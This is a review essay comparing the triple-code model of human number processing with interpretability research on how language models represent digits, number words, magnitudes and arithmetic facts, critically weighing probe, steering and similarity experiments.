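The triple-code model claims that people know the grammar of number names and also recall multiplication facts from verbal memory. *Representation of Multiplication Facts* (Moeller, Klein and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two versions of this second claim. The strong version is that people store the sounds of the words. The weaker version, which is the only one that could apply to a text-only model, is that they store associations between the words without their sounds.

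Some of the evidence comes from Lee and Kang, who found that repeating a meaningless string aloud while calculating impaired multiplication but not subtraction. However, participants had to produce the answers, so speaking may have interfered with retrieving multiplication facts rather than with the stored facts themselves.

Moeller and colleagues therefore used a task that doesn't require multiplication. Twelve students judged whether the middle number of three was exactly halfway between the others. They were faster when the numbers came from a multiplication table, as in 21, 24, 27 (2,490 versus 2,669 milliseconds), presumably because they recognised the sequence. This advantage shrank when the students repeated "pataka" aloud. Moeller and colleagues conclude that multiplication facts are at least partly verbal, which is about the strongest claim a sample this small can support.

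Evidence from brain damage also suggests that multiplication facts are stored verbally. According to *The two-network framework of number processing*, left-hemisphere strokes can impair multiplication, especially when they cut connections to language areas, while patients with right-hemisphere strokes kept the ability. However, *Contribution of working memory in multiplication fact network in children* (Soltanlou, Pixner and Nuerk, 2015) suggests that between grades 3 and 4 children come to rely less on verbal memory for these facts and more on visual and spatial memory.

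Bilingual people offer a more direct test, because a fact stored in words should be tied to one language. *Number transcoding in bilinguals* describes a study in which Spelke and Tsivkin trained Russian-English bilinguals on arithmetic in one language and found that they did worse in the other, whichever language came first.

Brain scans make this harder to interpret. Cerda, Suárez-Pellicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Basis of Simple Arithmetic Processing in a Native and Second Language*, tested 32 English speakers who had learned a little Spanish after the age of 10. The participants checked multiplications faster and more accurately in English, but the scans showed no difference between the languages in the temporal areas associated with stored facts, only in a frontal area associated with effortful retrieval. An earlier paper by the same group, *Arithmetic in two languages* (2024),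 found no difference in any of these areas in 29 people fluent in both languages.

So people's advantage in the language in which they learned arithmetic may come from how they retrieve the facts rather than from where or how the facts are stored. The scans could also have missed a difference, or people may silently turn the spoken words into digits. *Reevaluating the Language of Learning Advantage in Bilingual Arithmetic* raises this last possibility but considers it unlikely to explain why it found no difference between languages.

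### Whether models store arithmetic facts in words

No published study appears to have tested whether a language model stores its multiplication facts in words. The closest experiments test for either an advantage of words or rote memory, but not both.

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, gave models the same multiplications written in digits and in words. They measured difficulty as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits, which is 4 × 4 = 16 for 47 × 36. They estimated the difficulty at which each model would get half the problems right. For five of the six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this threshold differed by less than 2 points between the formats. The sixth, Grok 4.20, did somewhat better with digits (69.9 versus 65.3).

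Number words therefore gave no advantage, but this is weak evidence against verbal storage. Long multiplication depends on much more than the multiplication tables, and a model may convert the words to digits before it starts calculating. People also calculate more slowly with number words, yet Dehaene holds that they store the tables verbally.

There is better evidence that some arithmetic in models resembles rote recall. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the weights that a model uses to recite memorised text. They estimated how sharply its prediction error would rise if they changed the weights in a given direction, averaged over many texts. Directions that many texts rely on have a large effect, while those that matter for only a few passages have very little. They removed the directions with the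 least effect from three layers of OLMo 2 7B and compared its performance before and after:

| Task | Share of original performance |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

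Arithmetic thus has more in common with recitation than logical reasoning does. Merullo and colleagues suggest this may be because the model memorised the problems or because exact calculation needs specialised weights that little else uses. Even if the model memorised the problems, it could have stored them as digits rather than words. The experiment didn't compare the two formats, and its simplest arithmetic test used two-digit additions and subtractions rather than multiplication tables.

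An experiment on other kinds of facts suggests how to test for verbal storage. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned new facts by rote and couldn't recall them in another language if the names in them were different. Researchers could teach a model the results of a made-up operation in English words, then ask for them in digits and in Spanish. They would also need to teach some results in digits and test them in words. If the facts didn't transfer in either direction, the model would be storing them in the format in which it learned them, which is closer to Campbell and Clark's theory than to Dehaene's.

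The triple-code model predicts that if researchers blocked the conversion of digits into words inside a transformer that already knows its multiplication tables, the transformer would no longer be able to answer 7 × 8 but could still solve 7 − 5.

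## Numbers held as magnitudes

In the triple-code model, digits and number words have separate codes but share a single code for magnitude. A transformer with a similar magnitude code should arrange numbers by size, place larger numbers closer together as people do, and represent 7 and "seven" as the same amount. There is good evidence of the first two properties for digits. The third is much harder to assess because most experiments on magnitude leave out number words.

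### Three effects of a compressed number line

A logarithmic number line explains the distance effect, the size effect and the ratio effect. The size effect is that people compare 1 and 2 faster than 8 and 9, although both pairs differ by 1. The ratio effect combines the distance and size effects, with people responding faster when the larger number is a greater multiple of the smaller. They should therefore take about as long to compare 2 and 4 as 4 and 8, because both pairs are equally far apart on a logarithmic line.

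A language model does the same amount of computation for an easy pair as for a hard one, so it has no reaction time to measure. Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, used the similarity between activations instead. For two numbers with activations $a$ and $b$, they computed the cosine similarity

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

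which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. They assumed that the more similar two activations are, the harder it is to tell the numbers apart, and so the longer a person would take.

They tested six early models with 110 to 140 million parameters, including BERT and GPT-2, on the numbers 1 to 9. Each number appeared as a digit, a lowercase word and a capitalized word. For each effect they fitted a simple curve to the similarities and measured the fit with $R^2$, averaged here over models and layers:

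| Effect | Digits | Lowercase words | Capitalized words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Size | 0.842 | 0.596 | 0.519 |
| Ratio | 0.808 | 0.779 | 0.793 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the models have human-like distance and ratio effects in every format, but a size effect only for digits. In versions with about three times as many parameters, the size effect for digits was also weaker, at 0.678.

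The size test doesn't isolate compression, though. Shah and colleagues averaged each number's similarity to all the larger numbers. The numbers larger than 1 are 2 through 9, which are 4.5 away on average, while the only number larger than 8 is 9, which is 1 away. Average similarity therefore rises with size even if the numbers are evenly spaced. If similarity falls in proportion to distance, an evenly spaced line scores a perfect 1 on this test and a logarithmic line only 0.88. An evenly spaced line would also score about 0.7 on the ratio test. High scores on these tests are good evidence that the numbers are in order, but weak evidence that the scale is compressed.

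The low scores for words probably mean that some words are out of place. The distance test can hide this because it averages over many pairs. Another analysis by Shah and colleagues also suggests that some numbers are misplaced. They arranged each model's numbers along a single line that matched the similarities as closely as possible, then compared the positions with a logarithmic scale. The average correlation was 0.56. Even spacing would have given 0.95, so some numbers must have been out of order or some gaps very uneven. In GPT-2, for instance, 2 was too far from 1, and 9 was far beyond 8. They suggest that 9 may be unusual because so many prices end in it.

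Hu and colleagues looked for the same effects in digits within sentences. In the math version of Qwen2.5, the distance and ratio effects were nearly perfect. The size effect appeared in sentences about a greater number or the next number, but not in those about a smaller number or the previous one. Their test for the size effect was much the same, so this difference may not reflect a change in compression either.

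### Similarity is a poor substitute for reaction time

A model's confidence in its answers is a more direct measure of difficulty. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) measured GPT-3's confidence as the probability it assigned to the correct answer, divided by the total it assigned to "yes" and "no". Direct comparisons were too easy, so they first stated, for example, that x is three and y is seven, then asked whether x is less than y. They wrote all the numbers as words. GPT-3's confidence rose with the distance between the two numbers, both for one to nine and for one hundred to nine hundred.

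Number words can therefore produce a distance effect in a model's answers as well as in its activations. But GPT-3 was more confident about the order of consecutive months than of distant ones. Neighbouring months very likely have similar activations, which should have made GPT-3 less confident about their order.

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) measured both activations and answers in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In both models, the distances between the activations for digits followed a logarithmic scale. The models also had to choose the larger of two quantities described in phrases such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 75.2% of the time when one quantity was 5% larger than the other, and 89.2% when it was three times as large. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio. If more similar activations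 made quantities harder to compare, accuracy in both models should have depended mainly on the ratio.

Differences in how the models handle prompts may explain part of this contrast. With one prompt, Mistral got only 50% of simple digit comparisons right because it chose answers by their position, but with another it got over 97% right. Similarity describes how a model arranges numbers and can't show how easily it compares them.

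Cacioli also estimated each model's Weber fraction, the relative difference it needs to tell two quantities apart. It was 0.20 for Llama and 0.18 for Qwen2.5 7B, both within the range of 0.10 to 0.25 that Cacioli gives for people. But the confidence interval for Llama ran from 0.04 to 0.36, and Qwen's was wider, so the match may be a coincidence.

### Evidence for compression

The layout of the activations gives stronger evidence of compression. Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, all in digits, into five sentences and measured the distance between every pair. Three formulas competed to explain the distance $d$ between numbers $m$ and $n$:

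$$d = a + b\,|m - n|$$

$$d = a + b\,|\log m - \log n|$$

$$d = a + b\,|m^\beta - n^\beta|$$

The first describes an evenly spaced line and the second a logarithmic one. The third ranges from even spacing at $\beta = 1$ to nearly logarithmic spacing as $\beta$ approaches 0.

The logarithmic formula fit the data better than the even-spacing formula at every layer in the upper half of both models. In Llama, its $R^2$ was 0.83 to 0.88 at the best layers, compared with 0.14 to 0.32 for even spacing. The best value of $\beta$ was about 0.01. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern with a looser fit, and so did a version of Llama 3 without instruction tuning. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, also found roughly logarithmic spacing, using different methods.

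Cacioli attributes the spacing to small numbers being more common in text. In six million whole numbers from web pages, the frequency of $n$ was roughly proportional to $n^{-0.77}$. A system with limited capacity does best if it separates common values more finely than rare ones, and when frequency is proportional to $1/n$, the best scale is logarithmic. The explanation is plausible, but Cacioli didn't test whether training on text with different number frequencies changes the spacing. Frequency alone doesn't seem to create the pattern, since 26 nouns with similar frequencies had no such layout.

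These results are compatible with the digit circles and helices that other researchers found, because a model can have both a compressed scale for overall size and a more precise code for each digit. The experiment could hardly have detected a circle for the units digit, since all of Cacioli's numbers from 10 upwards except 15 end in 0. Cacioli also planned to look for repeating waves only if the smooth formulas fitted badly, and they did not fit badly.

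Hu and colleagues found a separate direction for number size in the math version of Qwen2.5. It was 88.8 degrees from the direction that separates odd from even numbers, so the two properties barely interfere. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so this angle isn't surprising by itself. The direction for prime numbers was only 68.8 degrees from the size direction, perhaps because primes become rarer as numbers grow.

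The compressed layout may have little to do with how models compare numbers. Cacioli trained a ridge probe to predict the logarithm of a number from the digits' activations, then shifted activations along the probe's direction while the models answered the questions about quantities in words. At layer 5 of Llama, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, four times as much as a shift in a random direction. At layer 23, where the layout is most clearly logarithmic, the shift had hardly more effect than a random one. Later layers might still use a number's size in a way that a shift along one direction can't affect.

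The result at layer 5 hints at a shared code, because the direction came from digits and also affected comparisons of numbers written as words, such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight". But the effect is small, and 26 numbers are too few to determine the direction well in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

### One size in two notations

Yuchi and colleagues tested more directly whether the code for size depends on notation. They made 11,200 pairs of numbers with two to nine digits, writing one number in each pair normally and the other in scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². They then used ridge probes to estimate each number's base-2 logarithm at its last token.

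The pooled probe described earlier, which can succeed by adding up unrelated directions, was typically off by 2.3% of a number's value on Mistral 7B. Probes trained on one notation and tested on the other did much worse, with an $R^2$ of 0.56 from ordinary decimals to scientific notation and 0.34 in reverse. The activations therefore contain precise information about size in both notations, but not along a direction that works equally well for both.

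The last token may explain some of this. In 5.7 × 10², the last token is the exponent, which gives most of the number's logarithm directly. Mistral reads 580 one digit at a time, so the last token is a 0, and the model must compute the size from the digits before it. The best probes for scientific notation were near the final layers.

The precision also depended on using artificial prompts. On numbers in scientific papers, the pooled probe's $R^2$ fell from above 0.998 to 0.51, and its typical error rose to 19%. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers with different roles in a text may occupy different subspaces. If so, the model might not have a single magnitude code even within one notation.

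### Accurate probes and inaccurate answers

Yuchi and colleagues also asked seven open models which number in each pair was larger, after showing them one solved example. A second kind of probe had to predict the right choice from the activation at the end of the question. They then fine-tuned the models to answer these questions, first in the ordinary way and then with an additional penalty when the probe was wrong:

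$$L = L_{\text{text}} + 0.02\,L_{\text{probe}}$$

The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

| Model | Probe | Answer after one example | Answer after fine-tuning | Answer after fine-tuning with the probe penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
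| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

Much of the gap between the first two columns came from the models not having learned the task, rather than from knowledge they couldn't express in their output. The probes learned from 8,000 solved problems, while the models saw one. Training the models on the same 8,000 problems raised their average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%.

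Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, as in the example they were given. When the researchers reversed the order in the example, Llama 2 always chose the first. Its score of about 50% came from copying a position, so it is almost no evidence of the model's ability to judge size. More examples helped every model, but the seven open models still did no better than chance when the numbers differed by less than about 7%. On the same pairs, OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini got 75 to 85% right.

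The probes also suggest that models do more than subtract one size from the other when they compare two numbers. When Yuchi and colleagues compared the sizes their first probes had estimated, they did no better than chance for numbers that differed by less than about 15%. The probe for the final choice was more accurate, and much more accurate in four of the models. Those models have probably compared the numbers by the end of the question, using finer information than the size probes recover.

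The additional penalty raised average accuracy to 94.8%, removing more than a third of the remaining errors. Yuchi and colleagues take this as evidence that better internal representations of size lead to better answers. However, the penalty trained the model to represent the correct choice at a layer 90% of the way through the network, so it may simply have been extra training on the same task. A penalty for misjudging the sizes themselves didn't help, perhaps because those estimates were already very accurate. The penalty also made Llama 3.1 slightly worse.

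Both notations consist of digits, so the experiment can't show whether 580 and "five hundred eighty" share a code for size. Transfer didn't work well even between these two digit notations, so it's risky to assume that it would between digits and words.

### Jumps at 10 and 100

A magnitude code that is independent of notation should treat the step from 9 to 10 like any other. In an experiment on six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters, Cacioli compared a purely logarithmic layout with one that adds a fixed distance when two numbers have different numbers of digits:

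$$d(m, n) = |\log m - \log n| + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the digit counts differ} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On a logarithmic scale, the step from 9 to 10 is 0.105, slightly less than the 0.118 from 8 to 9. With the extra term, the first of these steps becomes 1.105. The scale with the extra term matched the activations better than the plain logarithmic scale in all six models, at every layer in the main analysis. In the activations, the step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average of the other steps nearby, while the same ratio at 15 was close to 1.

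The jump was larger at 100, where including the extra term raised the correlation with the activations' distances by 0.16 to 0.48, depending on the model, compared with 0.02 to 0.09 at 10. At 150, where the number of digits doesn't change, the same kind of term added at most 0.04.

A number's size still accounted for much of the layout, but its notation clearly affected the layout too. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* reached a similar conclusion from models' similarity judgements, which combined the numerical and string-like properties of numbers.

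Cacioli attributes the jumps to the format of the input. Temperatures showed no comparable jump between cold and hot, so a familiar category doesn't seem to be enough to produce one. Made-up words such as "glorp", which a prompt put in a fixed order, produced only a slight jump. But 10 and 100 are also rounder numbers than the controls, 15 and 150. Testing number words could separate these explanations, because "nine" and "ten" don't differ in their number of digits. If the jump remained, the special role of 10 would explain it better than its notation.

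The jumps also affected the answers of five of the six models. Their scores for the two possible answers were farther apart for pairs on opposite sides of 10 than for equally distant pairs on the same side. In the sixth model, Phi-3.5-mini, the jump in the activations had no measurable effect on this difference in scores, which is another case where distances between activations don't predict how easily a model compares numbers.

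Notation affects people too. Their response times for two-digit numbers change abruptly at multiples of ten, and some psychologists think people process tens and units separately. A jump at 10 therefore departs from Dehaene's ideal magnitude code, but not necessarily from human behaviour.

### A distance effect without a common scale

Units of measurement make the same problem harder, because a model has to combine a number with a unit to find a quantity's size. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. On a common scale, the difference between $r_1$ of unit $u_1$ and $r_2$ of unit $u_2$ is

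$$\log r_1 - \log r_2 + \log s(u_1) - \log s(u_2)$$

where $s$ is the size of the unit in metres or another base unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, this comes to about −0.04 with base-10 logarithms, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and fell sharply when they were nearly equal. Sasaki and colleagues found that this pattern has a different explanation from the distance effect of a number line, though the two look alike. For nearly equal lengths, the difference on the common scale explained only 2% of the variation in how strongly a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model preferred one length over the other. A prediction based on which length had the larger number and which had the larger unit explained 76%.

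When a model compares 110 cm with 1.2 m, the larger number suggests that the first length is greater, while the larger unit suggests that the second is. When the lengths are far apart, the two cues usually agree or one is much stronger, so the model can answer correctly without converting centimetres into metres. Sasaki and colleagues also changed the model's answers by altering the parts of its activations that represent the two cues. A distance effect therefore does not prove that a model has placed both quantities on one line, which further weakens the argument that such effects show a shared magnitude code.

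Cacioli found a similar lack of conversion in durations and distances. Equal amounts in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, had less similar activations than different amounts in the same unit. Llama and Mistral did no better than chance when asked which of two amounts was larger, although the activations for durations and distances followed a compressed scale as clearly as those for plain numbers.

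### Quantities without numerals

A text-only model can't see collections of things, but it can keep track of quantities that its input never states.

Some of these magnitudes come from memory. The question "Was Cristiano Ronaldo born before Lionel Messi?" contains no number, so a model has to recall something about their ages to answer it. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues found small subspaces that encode such numerical properties and changed the models' answers by altering the activations within them. These magnitudes may still derive from digits, since the model probably learned the birth years from text that stated them.

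A count the model makes itself is a better test. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text wrapped at a fixed width. To break lines in the right place, the model has to estimate how many characters the current line already contains. The text doesn't state this count, and the model receives tokens rather than individual letters.

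A linear probe applied after the model's second layer predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The model represents these counts along a curve that twists through about six dimensions, rather than along a straight line. Ten features cover counts up to 150, each responding to a limited range. These ranges widen as the counts grow, much as biological perception of number becomes less precise for larger amounts. The model seems to estimate the count rather than count characters one by one. Its first attention heads start with about four characters per token and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

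The model also compares this count with the width of the line. Some attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a small offset, and they respond most strongly when the count is slightly below the width. Together, several heads with different offsets show how much room is left. In one example, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activation for a count of 42 characters with the average activation for other counts. This changed whether the model started a new line, so the model does use the count.

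The representation of character counts is the closest parallel so far to an approximate magnitude code, because it estimates amounts, becomes coarser for larger ones and supports comparison. But it may serve only to format text. Researchers could test for a link to numerals by checking whether a probe trained on character counts also decodes the sizes of "42" and "forty-two".

Open models hold similar character counts. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) trained linear probes on text with lines of up to 150 characters. The probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.85 in Qwen3 8B and 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. Size alone doesn't explain the differences. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, predicted 19.7% of line breaks correctly, while a Pythia model with 410 million got 63.8%, possibly because Pythia's training data contained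 more text with fixed line widths. T-Tech didn't alter the counts, so these results don't show that the open models use them the way Claude does.

Models that accept images allow a test closer to the experiments on people, in which Eger and Dehaene's classifier was trained on digits and also worked on dots. Researchers could train a probe on pictures of one to nine objects and apply it to digits and number words. They would have to vary the size and spacing of the objects, or the probe might measure the area they cover instead of their number. If the probe also worked on 7 and "seven", researchers could swap the corresponding activations to test whether the model uses the same code to compare numbers in all three formats.

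## Shared and separate features for digits and number words

A transformer starts with different embeddings for 7 and "seven", and at the end it has to produce one or the other. In between, it could merge the two formats early and separate them just before the output, or it could keep them separate throughout. Researchers have investigated this by studying the activations for whole sums, the geometry of single-number representations, and the attention heads that continue sequences such as 1, 2, 3 or one, two, three.

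### From "5+3" to "five plus three"

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that a language model maps inputs as different as Chinese text, computer code and sums into one shared space in its middle layers. They borrow the idea from a theory of the brain in which an area at the front of the temporal lobe combines information from the senses. They also expect the main training language to anchor this space, so a model trained mostly on English should pass through English words for any input. For numbers, the proposal is closer to McCloskey's single abstract representation than to the triple-code model.

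Their arithmetic test used 1,123 short expressions, each a number of up to two digits plus or times a single digit. They wrote every expression in digits and in English words, then measured the cosine similarity between each digit version and each word version at every layer.

| Relation | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact translation | "5+3" and "five plus three" | 1,123 |
| Same value | "5+3" and "two plus six" | 13,293 |
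| Different value | "5+3" and "four plus nine" | 1,247,836 |

Exact translations had highly similar activations. Wu and colleagues give this result little weight because the embeddings of digits and the matching words are already close, so even a jumble of the same embeddings would produce it. They find it more interesting that same-value pairs were more similar than different-value pairs, which suggests that the activations reflect the expression's value.

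Part of that result has a simpler explanation. The second number is always a single digit, so two additions with the same value must have first numbers at most 8 apart, as in "52+3" and "forty-seven plus eight". More than half of the same-value pairs consist of two additions. Numbers of similar size tend to have similar activations, so these pairs would have similar activations even if the model never computed the sum. The same-value count seems to include the exact translations, because the same-value and different-value counts add up to all 1,123 × 1,123 possible pairs.

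The similarity also depends on the layer. After Wu and colleagues subtracted the average similarity for non-translations, exact translations had a clear advantage in the early and middle layers, which then gradually shrank to almost nothing. Some decline is expected because the last layers prepare the next token, and "5+3" probably continues with an equals sign, while "five plus three" continues with a word.

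A fall in similarity doesn't mean that the model has lost what the two formats share. Suppose each activation is the sum of a shared part $v$ for the number and a part for the format. If all these parts are perpendicular and both format parts have length $\lVert f \rVert$, the similarity between 7 and "seven" is

$$\frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2 + \lVert f \rVert^2}$$

This is 0.5 when the format part is as long as the shared part and 0.1 when it is three times as long. Because $v$ is the same in both cases, a probe that reads $v$ would work equally well on both formats.

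### English words on the way to a digit

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues used unfinished equations such as "8=5+" as prompts, where the next token should be 3. They read the activations with the logit lens, which treats an activation from the middle of the network as if it were the final one and shows which token it would produce. They also plotted the path of 100 prompts through Llama 3 on a plane fitted to the output embeddings of ten digits and ten number words. The activations passed through the region of the English number words before reaching the digits, although no prompt contained a word.

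The probabilities from the logit lens suggest something weaker than a detour through a verbal code. The word "three" and the digit 3 were about equally probable until around layer 25, after which the digit became more probable. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, by contrast, the English translation of the next token was much more probable than the Chinese token from layer 17 until layer 31. For sums, the model seems to have determined the number before the format. The logit lens may also distinguish the two formats poorly, since an activation near the output embedding of "three" will score well on 3 if the two embeddings are close.

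Wu and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this space. Given "4=1+", it normally writes 3. They took the difference between the activations for "three" and "two" from prompts written in words, such as "Eight equals to five plus", and used it to shift the activation at the plus sign towards "two". They did this at layer 25 of Llama 3 and layer 30 of Llama 2. They counted the shift as successful if the model wrote 2 and then added "+1" to make the equation correct (4=1+2+1). With a strong enough shift, this happened for more than 90% of the 846 additions.

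A direction taken from number words can therefore control which digit the model writes, which is much better evidence of a shared feature than similarity alone. But this evidence concerns a late stage, when the model is choosing its next token, and doesn't show that the model uses a shared code to add. The repair is also weaker evidence than Wu and colleagues suggest, because once the model has written 2, its input contains "4=1+2", and a model that can do the sum would probably add "+1" anyway.

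They point out that English would be an awkward medium for calculation because number names vary so much across languages. In Danish, for example, 92 is tooghalvfems, which is built as 2 + (5 − 0.5) × 20.

### Parallel layouts for digits and words

Hu and colleagues asked whether different tasks share the geometric relations between numbers rather than the representations themselves. They looked mostly at one depth, three quarters of the way through each network. Their inputs included sentences about arithmetic and comparison, 900 Wikipedia snippets with numbers inserted at random, and 450 snippets that already contained a number. In the math version of Qwen2.5, the numbers 1 to 9 stayed in order when plotted along the activations' two main components, and digits and words formed nearly parallel layouts. In BERT, digits and words occupied distinct regions, but their arrangements also seemed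 to match along a diagonal.

Digits and number words would have parallel layouts if 3 and "three" differed only by a fixed shift that marks the format. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models apply the same relational structure to both formats in separate channels. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly these plots. The BERT plot uses t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but distorts the distances and directions between groups, so the gap and the diagonal are weak evidence. The Qwen plot avoids this problem, but its two dimensions capture only a limited part of the variation. Activations for digits and words were also about equally sparse (0.137 and 0.156 on their measure), but this describes only how activity spreads over the dimensions, so it can't show where the two formats lie.

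The better-known numbers from this work compare tasks, and they come from digits:

| Measure | Result between tasks |
|---|---|
| Procrustes disparity | about 0.010, against 0.077–0.273 after shuffling |
| Subspace overlap | mostly below 0.2, but 0.36–0.42 for the next and previous number |
| Canonical correlation | mostly 0.80–0.90, lower for parity and prime numbers |

The low overlap, low disparity and high correlation fit separate subspaces with the same layout, but these subspaces belong to different tasks, not to 3 and "three". Hu and colleagues had suitable activations for comparing the two formats with the same measures, but they didn't report that comparison.

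With only nine numbers and no shuffled baseline for the canonical correlations, it is also hard to tell how impressive 0.80 is.

Parity comes closest to a feature shared by both formats. In the math version of Qwen2.5, the parity direction separated odd from even numbers whether they appeared as digits or words, and it was almost perpendicular to the direction for size. However, the analysis appears to have fitted the parity direction to both formats at once, so it could be the sum of two unrelated directions, one for each format. It may also partly represent the word "odd", which the model reads just before the number in sentences such as "The set of odd numbers includes three". Applying the direction to numbers in sentences that don't mention parity would show whether the model represents 3 and "three" themselves as odd.

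### Features for the last digit

Earlier work with simpler inputs found clearer evidence of sharing. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads that move one step along an ordered sequence. Such a head raises the score of "Tuesday" when given "Monday", of "4" when given "3", and of "four" when given "three". To find these heads, the researchers passed single tokens, without any surrounding text, through the first MLP layer and then through one head's weights. A head qualified if the correct next item scored highest within its sequence for more than half of the tokens tested. They found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but none in GPT-2 Large.

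If one head can handle both 3 and "three", the two tokens must have something in common that it can use. Working on Pythia 1.4B, Gould and colleagues proposed that the activation for item $i$ of sequence $s$, measured after the first MLP layer, is a sum:

$$a(i, s) = v_i + v_s$$

Here $v_i$ is the position in the sequence and $v_s$ identifies the sequence. The tokens 3 and "three" would have the same $v_i$ and differ only in $v_s$, so digits and number words would have a merged code with a fixed shift for the format.

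Two trained linear maps separated each token's position from its sequence, so that the position of one token could be combined with the sequence of another. For example, the position of "February" and the sequence of "one" should give "two". This worked for every held-out pair, although the individual tokens could have appeared in other pairs during training. Roman numerals were a stricter test because they were left out of training. The position of "VII" combined with the sequence of "one" gave "seven", and the method failed only for "I", "V" and "X", which are also letters of the alphabet.

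The results were more mixed when the researchers passed these combinations to the successor head. It gave the right next item for 90% of the held-out pairs but only 12.5% of the Roman numeral combinations. Many of its mistakes had the right position in the wrong format. For example, combining the position of III with the sequence of "one" should have led to "four", but the head produced "fourth". The head thus preserved position better than format, as one might expect if the model represents them separately, but the two maps hadn't captured all the information the head uses.

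To find out what the position part contains, Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few features out of a larger set. For each number, they looked for the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number. Numbers with the same last digit often shared this top feature. In groups such as 2, 12, 22, ..., 92, an average of 58.5% of the tokens had the group's most common top feature. The researchers call these mod-10 features because they depend on the remainder after division by 10.

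The autoencoder was trained mostly on digits, so it could have learned features specific to them. A linear probe gave a cleaner test of transfer. Gould and colleagues trained the probe to predict the last digit of numbers from 0 to 500, written in digits, and then applied it without retraining to 102 other tokens, including number words, ordinals, months, days and Roman numerals. It got 94 right, including every number word from "one" to "nineteen", and missed January, December, Friday, Saturday, Sunday, V, X and XV.

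This is the most direct evidence that digits and number words share a feature early in a model. Levy and Geva's digit probes reached only 68.6% on the words "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B, but that test was harder because more than half of those words are compounds, such as "forty-two", that need several tokens. When a word fits in one token, the model can store the number's last digit with that token, but it has to assemble the number from its parts when the word is longer.

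Gould and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether the model's successor head depends on these features. They first switched off the units of the first MLP layer one at a time. Among the 16 units whose removal did the most damage, the most common pattern was a burst of activity every ten numbers. They then edited the features directly. When they removed the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head produced "eighth", as predicted.

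When the new last digit was larger than the old one, such edits succeeded in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They also worked for most number words from "ten" to "twenty". Edits towards a smaller digit mostly failed because successor heads are biased towards larger numbers, and for numbers written as numerals the result was often ten too high. The edits didn't work at all for days or letters. The head must therefore use other information too, and the shared features don't extend to every ordered sequence.

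### One circuit inside another

Continuing a sequence in a sentence takes more than one attention head. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) traced the whole circuit for continuing sequences of digits, number words and months in GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters). A typical prompt listed people born in February, March and April, then broke off after "born in" for a fourth person. The digit and number-word versions used the same sentences but replaced the months with numbers from 1 to 12.

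The researchers removed components one by one, replacing their activations with averages from scrambled sequences. They kept a component if removing it reduced the model's preference for the right next item to below 80% of normal. Several attention heads mattered for all three sequences. One detects items that follow each other in order, another passes this information to the last token, and a third, head 9.1 (head 1 in layer 9), attends to the latest item and raises the score of the next. Removing head 9.1 lowered performance by 35% on digits, 28% on words and 43% on months, while removing the MLP layer that follows lowered it by more than 90%. The logit lens usually showed the right answer only after that MLP layer.

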